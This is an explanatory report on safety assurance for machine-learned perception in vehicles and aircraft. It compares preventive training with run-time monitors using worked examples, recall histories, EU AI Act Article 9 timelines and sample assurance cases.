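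Before releasing a new version, developers can test it on a fixed collection of cases that the old version got right and count the failures separately for each hazard. Separate counts are needed because fixing two approaches where the old version drew no box does not make up for one new failure where the box is around the wrong runway. The collection has to include many cases for the hazards that matter most. If the new version gets all of 3,000 previously correct approaches right at airports with parallel runways, the regression rate there is below about 1 in 1,000 by the 3/n rule.

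Releasing an update to a few vehicles first can reveal a rare regression only if the developer looks for events more frequent than citations, such as every case in which a car starts moving near a bus with its lights flashing. The school-bus fault led to about 1.7 citations a week across the whole fleet. With the faulty release on a tenth of the cars, Waymo would have expected about one citation in six weeks. The August release had reached most vehicles by mid-September, before the first known event on 22 September.

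### Second repairs outside machine learning

Conventional products also come back for second repairs. NHTSA opened two other recall queries in the two weeks before the Waymo one. One concerns Ford Maverick pick-up trucks. Ford recalled some of them in September 2024 for a software update by dealers because the rear-view camera image could freeze, and five owners have reported frozen images after the update. The other concerns loose hardware inside battery packs for trucks and buses. Volvo Trucks recalled 13 vehicles for this in February 2025 and had expanded the recall to 174 by July. There were also reports of failures after the repair.

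A frozen camera image and a loose part have nothing to do with learning from data, so an incomplete repair is weak evidence that a learned component was involved. The form of the mistake does differ, however. Volvo's recall grew by adding vehicles, because the defect turned up in trucks the company had thought were sound. From the start, Waymo's construction-zone recall covered every car capable of driverless freeway driving, but the list of circumstances kept growing, with ramp signs in April, cones in May, and closed lanes again in October.

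## Choosing between prevention and run-time control

Waymo's construction-zone fix combined better recognition of roadworks with a rule that slows the car when it may already be in them. Developers of a new system also have to divide their effort between prevention and run-time control, usually before they have any incidents to learn from.

By default, safety engineers follow an order of precedence. They first try to remove a hazard, or at least reduce its risk, by changing the design. If that is not enough, they add safeguards, and they warn users about any remaining danger. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, calls this the three-step method. For a machine with an exposed drive belt, the designer would first look for a layout without the belt. If there is none, the designer would put a guard around the belt and use a warning sign only for the remaining risk. Removing the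 belt comes first because people can leave a guard open or fail to read a sign.

### The order in European law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets out a similar sequence for high-risk AI systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then add control measures for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be acceptable.

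As in machinery safety, the first step includes both eliminating a risk and reducing it through design. More images of parallel runways would count as part of this step, although they only make a wrong bounding box less likely. Passing the crew's runway selection to the vision system goes further, since it removes one of the ways the aircraft can line up with the wrong runway.

The EU AI Act does not define "acceptable" risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the term to proportionality and to the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On that reading, a developer with a good run-time monitor would still have to fix a known gap in the training data if the fix was cheap.

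The dates depend on the product. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products:

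| Kind of AI system | How Article 9 applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification | Directly | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices | Directly | From 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | Through new requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in civil aviation | Through future aviation rules | No deadline in the amending law |

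The third row shows a change of approach. The AI Act would have applied directly to machinery makers, but the Commission now has to write matching requirements into machinery law. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, makers will not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The landing system falls under the last row. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 9, into account and respect the technical particularities of aviation. Those rules could therefore depart from the order of precedence. Until they exist, Article 9 does not require the maker of a landing aid to divide effort between prevention and run-time control in any particular way.

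### Should learned components follow the same order?

One reason to put prevention before run-time control is that a preventive measure does not depend on detecting an error in time. A monitor has to detect the error, and is often a learned component too. According to the National Academies, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar objects can fail because it relies on the network's internal representation of the image, which captures only what the training task requires. For example, a detector that learned to find runways by their edges and markings may have no internal value that changes when the runway is flooded, in which case the monitor would not detect the flood.

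Developers can test a run-time monitor on unfamiliar examples they kept out of training, but the result is valid only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet in service. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

The main argument against putting prevention first is that developers cannot complete it. Learned perception will always make some errors, and a system in an open environment will encounter new things even inside its operational design domain. Run-time control can also help when nobody knows what is wrong. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and move closer until the system can identify it.

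Prevention also becomes more expensive as it succeeds. Developers can plot a network's accuracy against the amount of training data, and the resulting learning curve often follows a regular law. Suppose that the error rate falls in proportion to

n^(−0.3)

where n is the number of images. Halving the error rate then takes about ten times as many images, so a team that started with 30,000 would need 300,000, and three million to halve it again. The exponent is invented, and well-chosen images can do much better than more of the same. The National Academies treat the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the remaining error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. This is hard to reconcile with a strict order.

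Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest that reactive measures are suitable when they are fairly cheap to build and there is enough time to intervene after detecting a problem. This advice is based on experience with software built around language models rather than a test, but both conditions make sense for physical systems too. The landing system meets the second condition only while the aircraft is high enough for a go-around.

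The order of precedence is still sound for changes that eliminate a hazard. It gives much less reason to rank additional training above a monitor, because both leave the hazard in place and make harm less likely.

### A simple model

The comparison is easier with a formula:

residual rate of harm = exposure × error rate × share undetected × share not contained

Exposure is the number of approaches per year, and the error rate is the share of approaches on which the detector boxes the wrong runway. The share undetected is the fraction of those errors that the monitor misses. The share not contained is the fraction of missed errors that also get past every other safeguard, such as the crew looking out of the window. The formula assumes that every alarm leads to a successful go-around. If a go-around fails, the error that prompted it has to count as undetected.

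Suppose an airline flies 100,000 approaches a year, the detector marks the wrong runway on 1 in 1,000, and the crew catches 90% of the errors that reach them. The developers can halve the error rate, or they can add a monitor that catches half the errors but raises a false alarm on 1 in 200 good approaches.

| | Neither measure | Error rate halved | Monitor added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-runway errors | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
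| Errors the monitor misses | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Errors nothing stops | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Needless go-arounds | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Better training and a run-time monitor each halve the residual risk, and together they cut it to a quarter. But the monitor sometimes interrupts service when the component is working correctly, so better training is preferable if the two cost the same to develop.

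The monitor also seems less worthwhile once the detector has improved. With the original detector, it causes 100 needless go-arounds for each uncontrolled error it prevents. With the improved detector, it causes 200, because there are fewer errors to catch but just as many false alarms.

Go-arounds also carry some risk. With the original detector, the monitor triggers about 550 go-arounds a year, 50 of them justified, and prevents five uncontrolled errors. Its benefit would disappear if about 1 go-around in 110 led to equally serious harm. The real risk is presumably far lower, but a designer should make this comparison for any system whose safe state carries risk.

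### Errors from conditions nobody foresaw

The two measures stop being equivalent if some errors come from conditions that were unknown at design time. Suppose that 60 of the 100 errors arise in conditions on the developers' list, such as parallel runways, and 40 in conditions that nobody thought of. Retraining can target only the first group. A monitor's performance on the second group depends on how it works:

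| Measure | Known conditions: errors left | Unforeseen conditions: errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Retraining that halves the known errors | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Monitor tuned on known conditions (catches 50% and 10%) | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Satellite-navigation check (catches 50% of both) | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The tuned monitor is hardly better than retraining, and it raises false alarms. The argument that run-time control protects against the unknown therefore applies mainly to checks like the last one, which compares the computed position with a separate source and doesn't depend on why the detector went wrong. Even that check could miss errors if an unforeseen condition affects both sources.

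Tests before release will not reveal the 40 unforeseen errors unless the test set happens to include the conditions that cause them. A team might measure only the other 60 errors in 100,000 approaches, halve them, and report a 50 per cent reduction when the true reduction, from 100 errors to 70, is 30 per cent.

### When better training leaves harder errors

Training can also change which errors are left for the monitor. Suppose 50 of the original 100 errors are easy to detect, for example because the box jumps between runways. The other 50 are hard to detect, for example because the box stays steadily around the parallel runway with high confidence. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the easy errors and 10 per cent of the hard ones, which is half of all errors.

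Now compare two ways of retraining that each remove 50 errors:

| | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Caught by the monitor | Missed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Retraining removes mostly easy errors | 10 | 40 | 13 | 37 |
| Retraining removes mostly hard errors | 40 | 10 | 37 | 13 |

Both versions halve the error rate, but the monitor misses nearly three times as many errors in the first version as in the second. In the first, the share of errors it detects falls from 50 to 26 per cent, even though the monitor itself is unchanged. A developer who assumed the share was still 50 per cent would expect 25 missed errors instead of 37.

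Developers should therefore measure the monitor again after every retraining. They can also use its weaknesses to decide what to train on. For example, if the monitor reliably catches missing boxes, new images of parallel runways are more useful.

### Evidence from separate studies

A direct comparison would test the same system with better training, with a monitor, with both and with neither. No such study seems to have been published for safety-critical perception. Studies of training and studies of monitors use different systems and measures, so they do not show how much better training would have to be to match the benefit of a monitor, but they support some cautious inferences.

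Training can be very effective against a known cause. In the runway comparison, labelling the near-boundary runways removed most of the misses in that group. The three simple monitors in the other runway experiment rejected about half of the wrong images, but also 39 per cent of the right ones. That is a much higher false-alarm rate than the 1 in 200 assumed above, though the experiment counted single images, not whole approaches.

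In the driving simulator, the simple safety layer prevented every collision, regardless of why the learned system had missed the obstacle. This supports using an independent check, although the layer also ended most of the journeys that were in no danger.

These results fit a division in which training deals with known causes and an independent check deals with the rest. They don't show what share of errors the check would have to handle. Developers could estimate that share from service records by checking whether the condition behind each confirmed error was on their list before release. If nearly all the conditions were listed, more training would be worthwhile, but if half were not, a better check would probably help more.

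A fair experiment would also give both sides the same budget. One team could spend it on images and another on a monitor, while a third team reserves several conditions for the final test. The results should include the errors that reach the autopilot and the good approaches lost, because lost approaches are the monitor's main drawback and would not show up in a comparison of accuracy alone.

### An assurance case for a driverless train

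Developers have to justify their mix of prevention and run-time control to people who did not build the system. They usually do this with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for building part of such a case. A team lists the known AI weaknesses relevant to its system and breaks each one down into specific goals. It turns each goal into a requirement that is either met or not met, then measures and improves the system until it meets every requirement. The results go into a table that an auditor can filter, for example by stage of development.

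Their example is the track detector of a driverless regional train, a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. The choice of requirements starts with basic questions. If one person labels only the metal rails and another labels the whole track bed, the network learns from contradictory examples. These are some of the entries, in simplified form:

| Weakness | Requirement | Evidence |
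|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | People have reviewed more than x% of the labels | Inspection report |
| Inaccurate labels | Training on deliberately damaged labels changes the score by at most a set amount | Comparison of two otherwise identical networks |
| Synthetic data | Scores on real and synthetic images differ by at most a set amount | Performance test |
| Synthetic data | Neurons respond similarly to real and synthetic images | Comparison of activation patterns |
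| Lack of robustness | The score stays above a limit in each listed condition, such as bad weather or dust on the lens | Tests on altered images |
| Lack of robustness | Experts approve the argument that deliberate attacks are not relevant | Written justification |

The requirements have to be met together. A network that performs equally badly on real and synthetic images would pass the third, so the case also needs the minimum scores in the fifth. The last row shows that a team can decide against a preventive measure if it gives reasons. Such attacks were judged very unlikely in the train's risk analysis, and Schnitzer and colleagues add that the benefit of training against them is disputed.

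All ten requirements in the published extract concern data preparation or modelling. None covers a monitor, a fallback or the train's response to an error, although the method could include such requirements. The extract therefore supports a case for prevention but doesn't show that prevention is enough. The thresholds are also still open, because experts have to set them for each application.

A label check with a threshold shows at most that wrong labels are under control, so Schnitzer and colleagues overstate the goal when they describe it as demonstrating the "absence" of each weakness. They state clearly that the method does not estimate the probability of harm, which is a more important limit. A developer who met all ten requirements would still not know what error rate to put into the formula above.

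### The traffic-sign example

A second example starts from the vehicle's safety requirements instead of a list of weaknesses. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI, applies the automotive standard to a detector of traffic signs. (Richard Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York, not the transport journalist mentioned earlier.)

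Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers may use architectural measures (such as a second source of information), development measures (such as better training data), or both. The specification sets no order of precedence between them, but developers must argue that the combination they choose is effective.

The analysis begins with how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable for the whole vehicle. From this and similar considerations come three requirements for the detector:

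- It must detect stop signs on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99 per cent of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

As requirements for the learned component, these figures make sense only if there is run-time control downstream. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent rate of false detections means one every ten seconds on a road without stop signs. The car would be unusable if it braked for each of them, so later software has to combine several frames before it acts.

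However, a detector could meet the first requirement by finding 19 of every 20 signs in all frames and never finding the twentieth, since it would still detect signs in 95 per cent of frames. Combining frames would not recover the missing sign, so the case would need a second limit on how many signs the detector misses for several frames in a row.

Hawkins then translates the three requirements into a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is convenient for training, but the score combines misses, false detections and misplaced boxes, so the developers have to show that a detector that reaches it meets all three original requirements. The detector also has to reach the score across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

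The data must cover every viable combination of these conditions. The listed levels give 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 across all 43 classes of sign, while the dataset has roughly 52,000 images. Some combinations can be ruled out, and the team merged rare classes, but a reasonable requirement can still quickly exceed what a large dataset can cover. The team filled some gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

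Developers can combine prevention and run-time control to handle fog. In the tests, the chosen network kept its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If cars will meet thicker fog, Hawkins suggests that the developers could add design or data measures, or renegotiate the requirements so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. The software that prepares the images can also reject images that are too dark or noisy, which may trigger a safe state. A similar check for fog could enforce the limit, but it would need its own evidence, because the haze level in an altered image does not measure visibility on the road.

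### The case for the landing system

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that people sometimes use assurance-case diagrams to defend decisions the team has already made. The paper builds on Assurance 2.0, a method that also requires developers to record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and to either answer each one or explicitly accept the remaining risk.

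For the landing system, a case that covers both prevention and run-time control might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector boxes the wrong runway on at most 1 approach in 1,000 | Tests with the airline's own mix of airports | Service includes conditions missing from the tests |
| The independent check catches 99% of these errors | At least 300 inserted errors, all caught, at realistic runway distances | The detector and the check rely on the same wrong coordinates |
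| Alarms lead to a successful go-around | Simulator trials that include slow crews | The error begins too close to the ground |
| Needless go-arounds are rare enough | False alarms per approach on recorded landings | The records contain little bad weather or low sun |

The defeaters can help the team decide where to spend the next part of the budget. If the team can't rule out shared coordinates, it needs a second source for the runway's position, and more training images will not help. If the main doubt is about errors close to the ground, a more sensitive monitor may not help, because the aircraft has no time to respond. The team would then have to make those errors rarer through training, or stop using the system at a greater height.

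Retraining reopens the first two claims together, so the team has to repeat the tests of both before it can reuse the argument.
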